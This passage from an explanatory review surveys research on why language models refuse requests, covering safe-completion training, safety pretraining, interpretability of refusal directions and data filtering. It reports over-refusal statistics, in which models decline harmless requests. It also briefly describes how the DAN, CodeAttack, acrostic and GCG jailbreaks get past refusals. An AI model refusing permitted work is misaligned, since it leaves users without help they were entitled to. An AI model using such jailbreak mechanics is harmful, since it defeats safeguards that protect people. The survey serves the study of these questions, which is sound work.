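One of the examples is a request for a story about murdering a warthog, paired with a refusal. Training on it raised the weight of the feature for violent or sadistic scenes, as one would hope, but it also raised the weight of a feature for describing religious and ethnic groups and lowered the weight of one for copyright permissions. A refusal on one subject can therefore affect how a model treats unrelated subjects. These attributions are tentative because the formula predicts refusals only modestly better than always guessing the more common outcome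 (67 percent accuracy versus 63 percent on one set of harmful prompts).

Fine-tuning on all 200 examples raised the model's refusals of harmful requests from 74 in 100 to 97. The precision figures that Habibi and colleagues report imply that its refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 4 in 100 to 38. The model must have complied with at least 34 of those 38 requests before the fine-tuning, so it can't have refused those 34 out of ignorance.

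Habibi and colleagues then removed the examples that seemed to act mostly on the wrong features and retrained the model. It still refused 96 harmful requests, and false refusals fell to 28. They did not try removing the same number of examples at random, so some of the improvement may come from having fewer examples or a different balance between refusals and helpful replies.

### From refusals to safe completions

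OpenAI has moved away from training its models to choose between full compliance and outright refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model trained the older way. o3 received two requests for the same technical details about igniting a fireworks material from a distance. It gave a full answer, with figures and a list of parts, when the request read like an engineering exercise, but replied only that it couldn't help when the request sounded more like a plan to set something off. o3 could produce the answer, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the refusal.

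For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to what it calls safe completions. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model three kinds of reply: a direct answer, general guidance that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. During reinforcement learning, each reply *i* to a safety-related prompt then earns the reward

*r*ᵢ = *h*ᵢ × *s*ᵢ,

where *h*ᵢ is a score for helpfulness and *s*ᵢ is a score for safety, both between 0 and 1. Suppose that a detailed but dangerous answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a refusal with useful alternatives scores 0.6 and 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give whatever help it safely can.

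OpenAI also changed its rules on what counts as harmful. Under the old policy, a model refused any request that came too close to asking for advice on wrongdoing. Under the new one, a reply counts as harmful if it would make a harmful act meaningfully easier, so a model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work.

Yuan and colleagues compared the two approaches in a pair of models similar to o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model. The models had the same architecture and pretraining corpus and differed only in their safety training, so differences in how they declined came from that training. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, the model trained on safe completions was safer when a request could have either a good or a bad purpose. On clearly malicious requests, the two were about equally safe, but the safe-completion model's safe replies scored over one point higher for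 helpfulness on a four-point scale, where a bare refusal gets the lowest score.

A model trained with this reward gets practice at the permitted parts of a sensitive task, such as explaining general principles of computer security, but it gets no reward for a clearly dangerous answer, however competent the answer is.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on replacing bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives. As models adopt this style, counting stock phrases will become an even less reliable way to measure how often they decline.

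### Refusals before post-training

Developers can also teach refusal before post-training begins. *Safety Pretraining* turns the most harmful web pages into dialogues with refusals and combines these with other kinds of text. A language model rewrites less harmful pages to keep the facts and explain the dangers. It also turns the refusal dialogues into articles with a moral lesson. The researchers also scatter a special warning token through harmful passages. When the finished model writes a reply, a search procedure can discard continuations likely to lead to that token.

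The team gave its 1.7-billion-parameter models the same kind of post-training, including safety examples, and nearly all of them refused harmful requests reliably. But after further training on school mathematics problems, a model pretrained on ordinary web text complied with 38.8 percent of harmful requests. This rate fell to 33.6 percent with the rewritten pages added to pretraining, to 25.1 percent with the refusal dialogues added, to 20 percent with the moral lessons added, and to 8.4 percent with the warning tokens as well.

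Mathematics problems made the models refuse less, even though the problems contain nothing about weapons or fraud and so can't have taught the models anything about those subjects. This is hard to explain if the models had been refusing because they knew too little. The interventions that made refusals last longer also kept much of the factual content of the harmful pages.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when they introduced this material. They trained three models of the same size on 600 billion tokens, starting with harmless text and adding the safety material after 0, 20 or 60 percent of training. A fourth model saw only harmless text, and its base version was the least safe of the four.

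With ordinary generation, the base models were safest when the material was added 20 or 60 percent of the way through training. After the extra mathematics training, starting at 20 percent worked best. Starting at the beginning was better when the models used the warning tokens to choose their words, presumably because they had more time to learn what the tokens mean. With ordinary generation, earlier starts did not make the models refuse more harmless requests.

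As Sam and colleagues acknowledge, when a model started seeing safety material also determined how much of it the model saw. A model that started at 60 percent saw it only in the last 40 percent of training. Its good results as a base model are more striking because it had less than half the exposure. But the experiment can't separate the benefit of starting early from the benefit of seeing more material.

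A large amount of reinforcement learning may weaken the effect of earlier text. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of documents added in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training. The researchers trained one copy of a model the size of o4-mini on 230,000 invented documents, about 340 million tokens, in which AI systems face a choice and behave well. They trained a second copy on documents in which AI systems behave badly, and a third on neither set. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning.

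On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the three models scored in the expected order. In most conversation-based tests, the models trained on good and bad examples behaved about equally well. In agent tests, all three had similar average scores. Further reinforcement learning generally affected behaviour more than the documents did.

This is only indirect evidence about refusals, because the documents describe AI systems being honest or deceptive and don't show an assistant declining requests. They also contain far less text than the rewritten pages in *Safety Pretraining*, which total more than 100 billion tokens. Refusals learned from a larger and more direct set of examples might be more likely to persist through reinforcement learning.

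OpenAI left out safety training so that it would not obscure the effect of the documents, and describes the resulting models as "functionally helpful-only", which normally means that a model complies with harmful requests as well as harmless ones. The models had gone through standard pretraining, with whatever gaps that corpus has on weapons or hacking. If scarce data on those topics were the main cause of refusals, the models should still have refused requests about them. However, OpenAI gives no refusal rates for these models, so they may have refused some requests.

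## Declining and not knowing inside the model

A model may begin with "I'm sorry, but I can't" both when asked about a person who doesn't appear in its training data and when asked for malware. If refusals come from scarce training data, the malware request should also trigger the internal processing that the model uses for unfamiliar topics. Researchers can partly check this by comparing the model's activations in the two cases.

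### How ignorance leads to a refusal

Thin coverage in training data can certainly cause knowledge-based refusals, so they are a useful comparison. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied how models recognise names. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models, which are now fairly old, for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

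The team then used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features, each of them a direction from a large dictionary. For each feature, the researchers calculated

score = (share of unknown entities that activate it) − (share of known entities that activate it),

and looked for one that scored well on all four kinds of entity. They reversed the subtraction to find a feature for known entities. The known-entity feature responds to "Michael Jordan" and to the film "12 Angry Men". The unknown-entity feature responds to "Michael Joordan" and to "20 Angry Men", which doesn't exist.

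These features affect whether the model answers. The researchers asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities. When they strengthened the unknown-entity feature, the model refused almost every time, and it also declined to answer a question about a famous basketball player. This artificial boost was about twice the size of the activations themselves. When they removed the feature's direction from the model's parameters, refusals became much rarer. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

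The autoencoders learned their features from the base model, so the model could already distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones before post-training. Refusing in response to an unfamiliar name takes further training. To reduce invented answers, Gemma 2's developers included training examples that encourage refusals.

In 2025, researchers traced more of the process in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. One example used the question of which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model has no information about anyone by that name. It produced "pickleball" when given a sentence about him to continue, as a base model would, but when a user asked the question in a conversation, its reply was an apology that it could find no record of him.

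The conversation format activates a group of "can't answer" features, apparently for any question put to the assistant, so the model declines by default. When the question is about Michael Batkin's sport, his name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" group. The word "sport" activates features that push the model towards naming a sport, but the model apologizes instead because nothing about Batkin activates the "known answer" features, which would have suppressed the "can't answer" group. When the same question is about Michael Jordan, features related to him activate the "known answer" features, and the model says basketball.

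When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Switching off the refusal gave it no new information about him. The account is incomplete, however. The researchers had to change the features by large amounts to get interesting effects, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan.

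The mechanism also seems to depend on whether the name is familiar rather than whether the model knows the fact in question. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper he did not write. When asked about a less famous researcher, it said it couldn't name one with confidence. If the mechanism also applies to subjects, it poorly explains most safety-based refusals. Explosives, drugs and passwords are familiar subjects, so a model with gaps in its knowledge of them should tend to answer, perhaps badly.

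### Comparing the two kinds of refusal

In September 2026, Son and colleagues published the most careful comparison so far. Its matched prompts include the requests for a phone number. Each set has four prompts: an unanswerable one, a forbidden one, and a harmless control for each. Son and colleagues kept a set only if all six of their models refused the unanswerable and forbidden prompts and answered both controls. The final collection has 213 sets on 20 topics, including forged documents, malware and medical advice.

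The six models were three chat models, from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, and a retrained copy of each. Chat models usually learn to admit ignorance and to refuse for safety at different stages and from different data, which could make the two kinds of refusal look different inside the model for reasons unrelated to their causes. To control for this, all three copies were retrained the same way, first on examples of admitting ignorance and then on examples of safety-based refusals.

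The researchers then calculated two directions at each layer:

**k** = mean (activation on an unanswerable prompt − activation on its control),

**s** = mean (activation on a forbidden prompt − activation on its control).

Subtracting the controls removes most of the effect of topic and wording. At the layer where **k** and **s** were most similar, their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79, depending on the model. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to 0, so the overlap is large.

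It is far from complete, though, since a similarity of 0.75 corresponds to an angle of about 41 degrees. If each direction has length 1, the part along the line midway between them has length √((1 + 0.75)/2), or about 0.94. The part at right angles to that line, which is specific to one kind of refusal, has length √((1 − 0.75)/2), or about 0.35.

To test whether the overlap works equally well both ways, Son and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations, one to tell forbidden prompts from their controls and another to tell unanswerable prompts from theirs. They then tried each classifier on the other kind of prompt. The table gives the percentage of prompts the classifiers got right in the three original chat models. Guessing would get 50%.

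| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety classifier on safety prompts | 81.8 | 81.6 | 85.6 |
| Safety classifier on knowledge prompts | 84.7 | 80.5 | 85.9 |
| Knowledge classifier on knowledge prompts | 94.7 | 96.2 | 96.2 |
| Knowledge classifier on safety prompts | 58.9 | 58.0 | 58.6 |

The safety classifier did about as well on knowledge prompts as on the safety prompts it was trained on, but the knowledge classifier did little better than chance on safety prompts. The pattern was the same in the retrained copies and in two newer models, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B.

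This result counts against the scarcity explanation, because a classifier that can detect not knowing should also detect safety-based refusals if they are a form of not knowing. Even if the classifier only learned to spot invented names, the result would mean that the forbidden prompts lack the sign of unfamiliarity found in the unanswerable ones, which also counts against the scarcity explanation.

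A better objection is that most of the unanswerable prompts concern things that don't exist, so the corpus contains nothing true about them. The scarcity explanation is about real subjects with little coverage, such as a procedure described on two obscure forums. A model might represent these subjects differently from nonexistent ones, but Son and colleagues did not test whether it does.

### Training one kind of refusal affects the other

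In the most plausible version of the causal claim, a model that learns to admit ignorance about obscure facts carries the habit over to forbidden subjects. While choosing how to retrain their models, Son and colleagues trained copies on only one kind of refusal, which provides a rough test. The table shows how often the models declined harmful requests from AdvBench and trivia questions from TriviaQA before and after this training.

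| | Harmful requests declined, before and after training on admitting ignorance | Trivia questions declined, before and after safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 21% → 31% | 17% → 32% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12% → 24% | 25% → 40% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 57% → 70% | 12% → 42% |

Training models to admit ignorance does seem to make them refuse more in general. It raised refusals of harmful requests by 10 to 13 percentage points. The starting rates on AdvBench are oddly low, given that the same Llama model refused every unsafe request in XSTest. The size of the change is therefore more informative than the rates. The models were finished chat models that had already learned to refuse, so the result can't show that training on admitting ignorance would produce safety-based refusals on its own.

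Safety training had at least as large an effect on trivia, and this effect is harder to attribute to ignorance. Llama's share of correct answers fell from 63 to 49 percent while its share of wrong answers stayed at about 19 percent, so nearly all of the extra refusals replaced correct answers. Llama may have lost some knowledge, since the training also lowered its general test scores somewhat, but it could probably still have answered most of the questions it newly refused. Someone who saw only the finished model might underestimate how much trivia it knew.

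### One direction or several

Arditi and colleagues argued in 2024 that a single direction controls refusals of harmful requests. Later studies found a more complicated arrangement, and the disagreement affects how much we can conclude from the overlap between the two kinds of refusal.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of declining. Some were about safety, such as refusing to write hate speech. Others were about requests that were too vague, needed abilities the model lacks, or treated the model as human. Most pairs of directions had a similarity of only 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were almost unrelated. The safety directions resembled one another more than they resembled the directions for vague or impossible requests.

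These similarities are lower than those that Son and colleagues found, probably in part because the prompts were less closely matched. Joad and colleagues compared most of their 11 categories with a single pool of harmless prompts, so the directions also reflect differences in subject. Son and colleagues also reported the similarity at the layer where it was highest.

Despite these differences, adding any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect. At the strengths that Joad and colleagues chose for Gemma 2 9B, every direction made the model refuse at least 92 percent of both harmful and harmless requests. Lower strengths also raised both rates together, which matters because a strength that makes a model refuse almost everything would hide most differences between directions. The wording of the refusals varied. The direction for vague requests produced brief expressions of confusion,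 while directions from safety datasets produced references to harm or illegality.

Removing a direction gave less uniform results. Without the safety direction, the models mostly stopped giving safety-based refusals, but they still declined 30 to 50 percent of the requests in the vague, impossible and humanising categories. Those refusals must depend partly on something else. Another test used a mixed set of requests that Gemma had refused. Removing the direction for any one category reversed at most 14 percent of the refusals, whereas removing a direction calculated from all 11 categories reversed 81 percent. Removing the safety direction reversed only 2 percent, which is hard to reconcile with its large effect in the first test. Both tests suggest that the kinds of refusal have a lot in common but that no single category's direction captures everything they share.

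Using sparse autoencoders, Joad and colleagues found a core set of features that many kinds of refusal share, and a larger set that appear in only one or a few kinds. Some of the shared features seemed to represent harm in one dataset and the limits of the model's abilities in another.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion by training directions to control refusal instead of calculating them from averages. They found sets of directions that can be mixed in any positive proportions and still control refusal, as well as several directions that work independently of one another. Mistaken refusals may vary even more. According to *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), they are spread over more dimensions than refusals of harmful requests.

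### What a shared direction can show

There is good evidence that models use some shared machinery to produce both kinds of refusal, whether it is one direction or several. A shared direction might do little more than make words of apology more likely and words of agreement less likely, which both kinds of refusal have to do. Son and colleagues found that, in the final layer, the shared direction promotes "sorry" and "regret" and suppresses "yes" and "sure".

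The reasons for refusing separate in the last few layers, where activations for unanswerable prompts move towards words about what information is available, and those for forbidden prompts move towards words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues conclude that the model selects refusal first and the reason for it afterwards. This order could be misleading, since a model might represent the reason earlier in a form that their method doesn't detect.

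A shared direction doesn't prove that the two kinds of refusal have a common reason, because adding a direction can make a model refuse without any good reason. Lim and colleagues showed this in November 2026 by asking models who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony (Cleopatra). They calculated one direction from questions that models should leave unanswered for lack of a sound basis, and another from safety-based refusals. When they added the first, Llama 3.1 replied that there was no record of any such person. When they added the second, it replied that it couldn't provide information on that. Gemma 3 called the question a trick in one case and objected to sexually suggestive content in the other.

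The question was equally easy each time, so a claim about policy can be as unreliable as LLaMA 1's claims of incapacity.

### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Models also represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared activations at the last word or piece of a word in the user's instruction with those at the end of the standard formatting that follows it, just before the model's reply.

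The model answered some harmful requests and refused some harmless ones. At the end of the instruction, activations for the harmful requests it answered resembled those for other harmful requests, and activations for the harmless requests it refused resembled those for other harmless requests. Just before the reply, the activations instead reflected whether the model was about to refuse. A model can therefore refuse a request that it represents as harmless.

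To check that the harmfulness and refusal directions represent different things, the researchers took harmless instructions and added a question asking whether the instruction could cause harm. The model had to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise, which meant that a model that judged a request harmful had to give an answer that sounds like agreement. When the researchers added the harmfulness direction, the model changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly". When they added the refusal direction, it generally kept answering "No", even though the same direction makes models refuse ordinary requests.

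The harmfulness signal is also hard to remove. Zhao and colleagues report that it stayed largely unchanged in models they had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. According to *HARC*, a well-known role-play jailbreak called DAN weakens the refusal signal but leaves the harmfulness signal intact while the model processes the request. Another jailbreak, CodeAttack, hides a request in program code and weakens both signals, so that the request looks almost like a harmless one.

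Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* that the two signals are still connected in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Across seven categories of harmful request, some features were important for refusals in every category and others in only a few. The more specific features seem to represent subjects such as violence or drugs, and to act earlier in the chain that leads to a refusal.

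Suppressing the features for harm weakened the later refusal features by 48 percent in Gemma and 51 percent in Llama, while suppressing random features weakened them by only 5 and 19 percent. The probability that the reply opened with "I", as most refusals do, fell by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama, compared with 0.06 and 0.04 for random features. The models' refusals therefore depended heavily on detecting something harmful in the request.

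### Refusing requires some knowledge

Claude 3.5 Haiku provides a simple example of a refusal that depends on knowledge. It will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia, but declines to write one for cleaning with both. Mixing them produces a toxic gas, though nothing in the request or the product names indicates this. A model that had never learned this would have no obvious reason to refuse.

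The same model can start answering a harmful request before it recognizes what is being asked. In one example, a user hid the word "bomb" in the initials of four other words, then asked the model to put the initials together and explain how to make one. The model produced the word letter by letter, without combining the letters into an internal representation of the request, and began to comply. It started to object only in its second sentence, after its own reply had stated the request plainly.

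When researchers activated a feature for making bombs as soon as the word "bomb" appeared, the model could refuse immediately. Activating features that respond to the word in more general contexts raised the probability of a refusal to 6 percent at most. To refuse, the model had to represent what the user was asking for, not only the word.

At least in this model, features for a familiar subject therefore prevent a refusal when someone asks about Michael Jordan but help cause one when someone asks how to make a bomb. A model without knowledge of bombs would lack the features that trigger the safety-based refusal, though it might still decline because it lacked the answer.

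This counts against ignorance as the cause of safety-based refusals, but it doesn't show that the model could have answered well, because recognising a request takes much less knowledge than fulfilling it.

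## Does thinner coverage make refusal easier or harder to teach?

Removing text on a subject from the training data could make refusals harder to teach, because a model has to recognise what a request is about to refuse it on safety grounds. It could also make them easier to teach, if models can readily tell unfamiliar requests from familiar ones. Researchers have tested this by pretraining models on corpora with more or less text on a topic, then trying to control how each model behaves. Adding abusive text made abusive language easier to suppress, whereas one way of removing medical text made medical refusals easier to teach.

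### Filtering out abuse makes it harder to recognise

The earliest of these results comes from Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They scored the documents in C4 with Perspective API, a tool that detects insults, profanity and threats, and removed those above a chosen threshold. They pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter models on the rest. To test whether the models could recognise toxic text, they fine-tuned them all on the same labelled examples, so that any consistent differences would come from pretraining.

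The strictest filter removed 39 percent of C4. The resulting model produced much less toxic text, with a combined score 52 percent below the unfiltered model's, but its score for identifying toxic text also fell by 5 percent. Most of that loss came from two sets of deliberately difficult examples, on which its scores fell from 89 to 82 and from 84 to 76. It could still recognise obvious abuse, losing only a point or two on the two other tests. When the researchers instead removed the least toxic 8 percent of documents, identification improved slightly.

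Having less text overall doesn't explain the loss. A filter for writing quality removed more than half of C4, and the model trained on the rest identified toxic text about 2 percent better than the model trained on unfiltered data. Longpre and colleagues didn't test refusals, but a model that can't recognise subtle abuse will presumably also fail to decline subtle requests for it.

### Why rare concepts might be harder to control

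*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a geometric reason why more toxic text could help. A model has to represent more features than its activations have dimensions, so the features' directions can't all be at right angles. If the direction for toxicity overlaps with the direction for, say, medieval history, suppressing toxicity will also disturb what the model writes about that subject.

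They call this overlap entanglement. For feature *i* it is

*E*ᵢ = max |**v**ᵢ · **v**ⱼ| over all other features *j*,

where each **v** is a feature's direction, scaled to length 1. The product **v**ᵢ · **v**ⱼ is the cosine similarity of two directions, so *E*ᵢ is the feature's largest absolute cosine similarity with any other feature. The formula ignores the sign because changing a feature also disturbs any feature that points the opposite way.

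Some entanglement is unavoidable. If *N* features share *M* dimensions, and *N* is larger than *M*, the most entangled feature has a value of at least

√((*N* − *M*) / ((*N* − 1)*M*)).

With three features in a plane, this gives √(1/4) = 0.5, the value when the three directions are 120 degrees apart. Other arrangements make one feature more distinct and the others less so. If two directions are close together, for example, the third can be almost at right angles to both.

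Li and colleagues suspected that features with more training data get better positions. They trained a tiny model with four dimensions on artificial sequences from three random processes, each with four possible states, for a total of 12 features. For 12 features (*N*) in four dimensions (*M*), the lower bound is √(8/44), or about 0.43, but the typical value in the trained models was around 0.8. When one process supplied little of the data, its features were more entangled than the others. As the researchers added data from that process, its features' entanglement fell towards the average.

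### Adding text from 4chan

The same researchers then trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on mixes of C4 and text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the 4chan share from 0 to 25 percent in steps of 5 points.

To see how well the models represented toxicity, the researchers trained simple linear classifiers on the activations of each attention head, a component that passes information between tokens. The classifiers were on average 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points more accurate for the model trained with 25 percent 4chan text than for the model trained with none. This gain is small, but the number of heads with especially accurate classifiers also rose, and those heads are the most useful for controlling a model.

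The next step was to steer the models away from toxicity by shifting the activations of 30 attention heads during text generation. The table compares the model trained on C4 alone with the one whose training data was 10 percent 4chan text. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. The last column is the average next-token penalty on ordinary web text, which rises if steering damages the model's other abilities.

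| Training text and steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Penalty on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only, no steering | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only, weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only, medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| C4 only, strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, no steering | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
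| 10% 4chan, strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the C4 model. With weak steering, it was less toxic on both tests, with almost the same loss of general ability. Strong steering damaged the 4chan model much more than the C4 model, so it is fairer to compare medium steering of the 4chan model with strong steering of the C4 model, where the penalties are similar (2.85 and 2.88). In that comparison, the 4chan model did far better on ToxiGen but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts.

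Above 10 percent 4chan text, toxicity under steering began to rise again, though it stayed below that of the C4 model. The model with 10 percent 4chan text was also less toxic than the model without any after ordinary post-training. After preference training, it scored 27.5 on ToxiGen, against 38.9 for the model without 4chan text. The gap was much smaller after supervised fine-tuning, at 37.6 against 39.3.

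These experiments compare a little coverage with more, since C4 itself contains some toxic pages. They also measure how toxic a model's text is, and a model can write politely without refusing anything.

Li and colleagues came closest to testing refusals when they attacked the models with GCG, which searches for a string of characters to add to a harmful request so that the model complies. Under strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46 percent of 200 requests for the C4 model and 38.5 percent for the 4chan model. The difference is 15 requests, which could be due to chance. Without steering, the attack succeeded on at least 80 percent of requests for both models.

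*Safety Pretraining* measured refusals directly, including those of a model trained only on web text with the lowest harm score. After safety fine-tuning and the further training on school mathematics, that model complied with 43.8 percent of harmful requests, compared with 38.8 percent for the model trained on unselected web text. The researchers suggest that a model never trained on unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. That may be right, but a five-point gap between two models is weak evidence for it.

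### Removing medicine from the corpus

Rathi and Radford removed a whole subject from the training data instead of a style of writing. They chose medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show real ability with weapons. They wanted to remove clinical knowledge, such as symptoms, drugs and diseases, while keeping neighbouring subjects such as general biology. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on an educational selection of FineWeb.

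The researchers first needed a classifier to find the medical text. To make its training labels, they used a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, in which about 600 features related to medicine. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features responded strongly to it, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with a weaker response, so that all of "insert the catheter" counts as medical, not only "catheter". They trained a much smaller model on these labels and used it to classify the whole corpus.

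The paper compares three ways of filtering medical data. Document filtering drops every document that a classifier judges to be medical. Loss masking keeps all the documents, and the model reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. Token removal replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model can't read it either.

Filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents makes a difference because medical information is scattered. About 77 percent of documents contained some medical tokens. The document filter flagged only 18 percent of documents, and about half of the tokens in those weren't medical, so it discarded a lot of nonmedical text and still left medical passages in documents about other subjects. The weapons filters that EleutherAI and Anthropic tested also removed whole documents, so they probably left scattered passages about weapons too.

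To measure the effect, Rathi and Radford asked how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. If a filtered model uses computation *C*_f and an unfiltered model reaches the same average penalty with *C*_b, the slowdown is

*C*_f / *C*_b.

For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown was about 30 for document filtering and more than 7,000 for token removal, so a filtered model would need far more computation to match the unfiltered model's performance on medical text. In this set-up, the amount of training text grows in proportion to model size, so computation grows with the square of model size. A slowdown of 7,000 therefore means that the filtered model performs on medical text like an unfiltered model about 84 times smaller, with some 22 million parameters. That is smaller than any model in the main series, so the exact figure probably depends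 on extending a trend line. It is clearer that both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models.

The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, while their scores on subjects outside biology and medicine hardly changed. The lost knowledge was also slower to restore after filtering than after an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's activations on medical text. To get back to the unfiltered model's level, the largest model trained with medical tokens removed needed 13 times as much further training as the largest unlearned model, while the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much.

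Filtering also had to start early and be accurate. In models with up to 521 million parameters, waiting until 40 percent of the way through training made filtering about ten times less effective. When the researchers deliberately flipped some of the classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors weakened the filter considerably. A stricter threshold could make up for a poor classifier, but the model then lost some of its other knowledge.

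### What the filtered models did before anyone taught them to refuse

If scarce text causes refusals, removing nearly all text on medicine should make a model decline medical questions. Rathi and Radford gave their largest models ordinary chat training and then asked them common health questions. They published each of the three filtered models' replies to five randomly chosen questions, and none of the 15 replies is a refusal.

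Most of the answers were confident nonsense. When asked how adults get botulism, the model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the document-filtered model gave the answer that a cold occurs below 40°F and Covid below 70°F. Other answers got stuck repeating a phrase.

Fifteen replies are a small sample, and the researchers didn't report an overall refusal rate at this stage. The chat training may also have contained few examples of admitting ignorance, which would have given the models little chance to learn to do it. Even so, this comes close to testing the causal claim directly. The models had lost most of their coverage of a subject, and they answered badly instead of declining.

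### Teaching the filtered models to refuse

Rathi and Radford next fine-tuned the same models to decline medical questions. They paired health questions with one-sentence refusals and ordinary requests with normal answers. They repeated the training with three random seeds and tested the models on new questions of both kinds.

The model with medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it refused ordinary requests no more often. Since a refusal rate can't exceed 100 percent, the unfiltered model, which had the most medical knowledge, must have refused at most about half of the medical questions, even after training on refusals of that kind.

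Loss masking gave no such advantage, and the model trained with it refused slightly fewer medical questions than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model learned to refuse but not to discriminate well, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

That last result may depend on how the models had to refuse. In a second version of the experiment, the researchers trained the models to refuse with a single special token instead of a sentence. Token removal again led to far more medical refusals than no filtering. This time, the document-filtered model refused few ordinary requests and only slightly fewer medical ones than the unfiltered model did. So there is good evidence that token removal helped in this setting, but not that document filtering generally makes models refuse everything.

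### Unseen words and unseen uses

These results seem to conflict with the toxicity work, where removing text made a concept harder to recognise. Rathi and Radford argue that the two cases require different kinds of recognition.

In their argument, refusal training has to teach a model which requests to decline and which to answer. If a developer has removed all the medical tokens, medical questions contain words the model has hardly ever seen, while ordinary requests contain words it has seen many times. The model can then learn to refuse by detecting unfamiliar words, without understanding any medicine.

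Removing toxic text doesn't create this difference, because the words in an insult also appear in harmless sentences, so the model has still seen nearly all of them. But it has seen fewer examples of their hostile use, and it needs those examples to learn to tell hostile uses from harmless ones.

If this is right, a filtered model should also struggle to make distinctions within the subject it has lost, because all the words there are equally unfamiliar. Rathi and Radford tested this by training simple classifiers on the activations of 61-million-parameter models to tell text on neurology from text on infectious disease. The classifiers did much worse on the token-filtered models than on the unfiltered one, though they separated either subject from non-medical text about equally well in all the models. Rathi and Radford conclude that filtering doesn't allow fine control over several forbidden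 subjects at once.

The loss masking result also fits. Medical words appeared in that model's input throughout pretraining, so they weren't new to it, even though it was never trained to predict them. It was no easier to train than the unfiltered model.

Other results fit this argument less well. If unfamiliar words were easier to recognise as medical than familiar ones, classifiers should have separated medical from non-medical text better in the filtered models than in the unfiltered one. They did slightly worse, although the gap closed as the models grew. The argument can therefore explain why filtering did no harm, but not so easily why refusals doubled. It also doesn't obviously explain why the document-filtered model refused so many ordinary requests.

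Another possible explanation for the doubling is that the refusal examples had to compete with answers the unfiltered model could already give. Chat training had taught it to answer questions, and it had plausible answers to medical ones. A model that can only produce nonsense about botulism may not strongly favor any particular reply, which would make a short, predictable refusal easy to learn. Rathi and Radford's experiment can't separate this explanation from theirs.

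Removing a second subject from the corpus could help show whether the model had learned to refuse whatever was unfamiliar. Suppose a developer removed both medicine and heraldry, taught the model to decline medical questions, and then asked it about coats of arms. A model that refused unfamiliar subjects in general would refuse those questions too. The published test couldn't reveal this because its ordinary requests were mostly on subjects the model had read about.

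Such a model would nearly fit the scarcity explanation, because its refusals would depend on its ignorance. But it would still have needed examples of refusals to learn from. Son and colleagues' comparison of the two kinds of refusal also suggests that ordinary assistants don't work this way.

EleutherAI argues for filtering only precise facts, and suspects that exposure to bad text helps with tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) similarly argues that some toxic text helps models learn what bad outputs look like, but accepts that developers may still need to filter out certain technical material. Both positions are compatible with Rathi and Radford's, but they concern what a model is able or inclined to do, while only Rathi and Radford try to explain how it recognises a request.

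### Refusing what was never in the corpus

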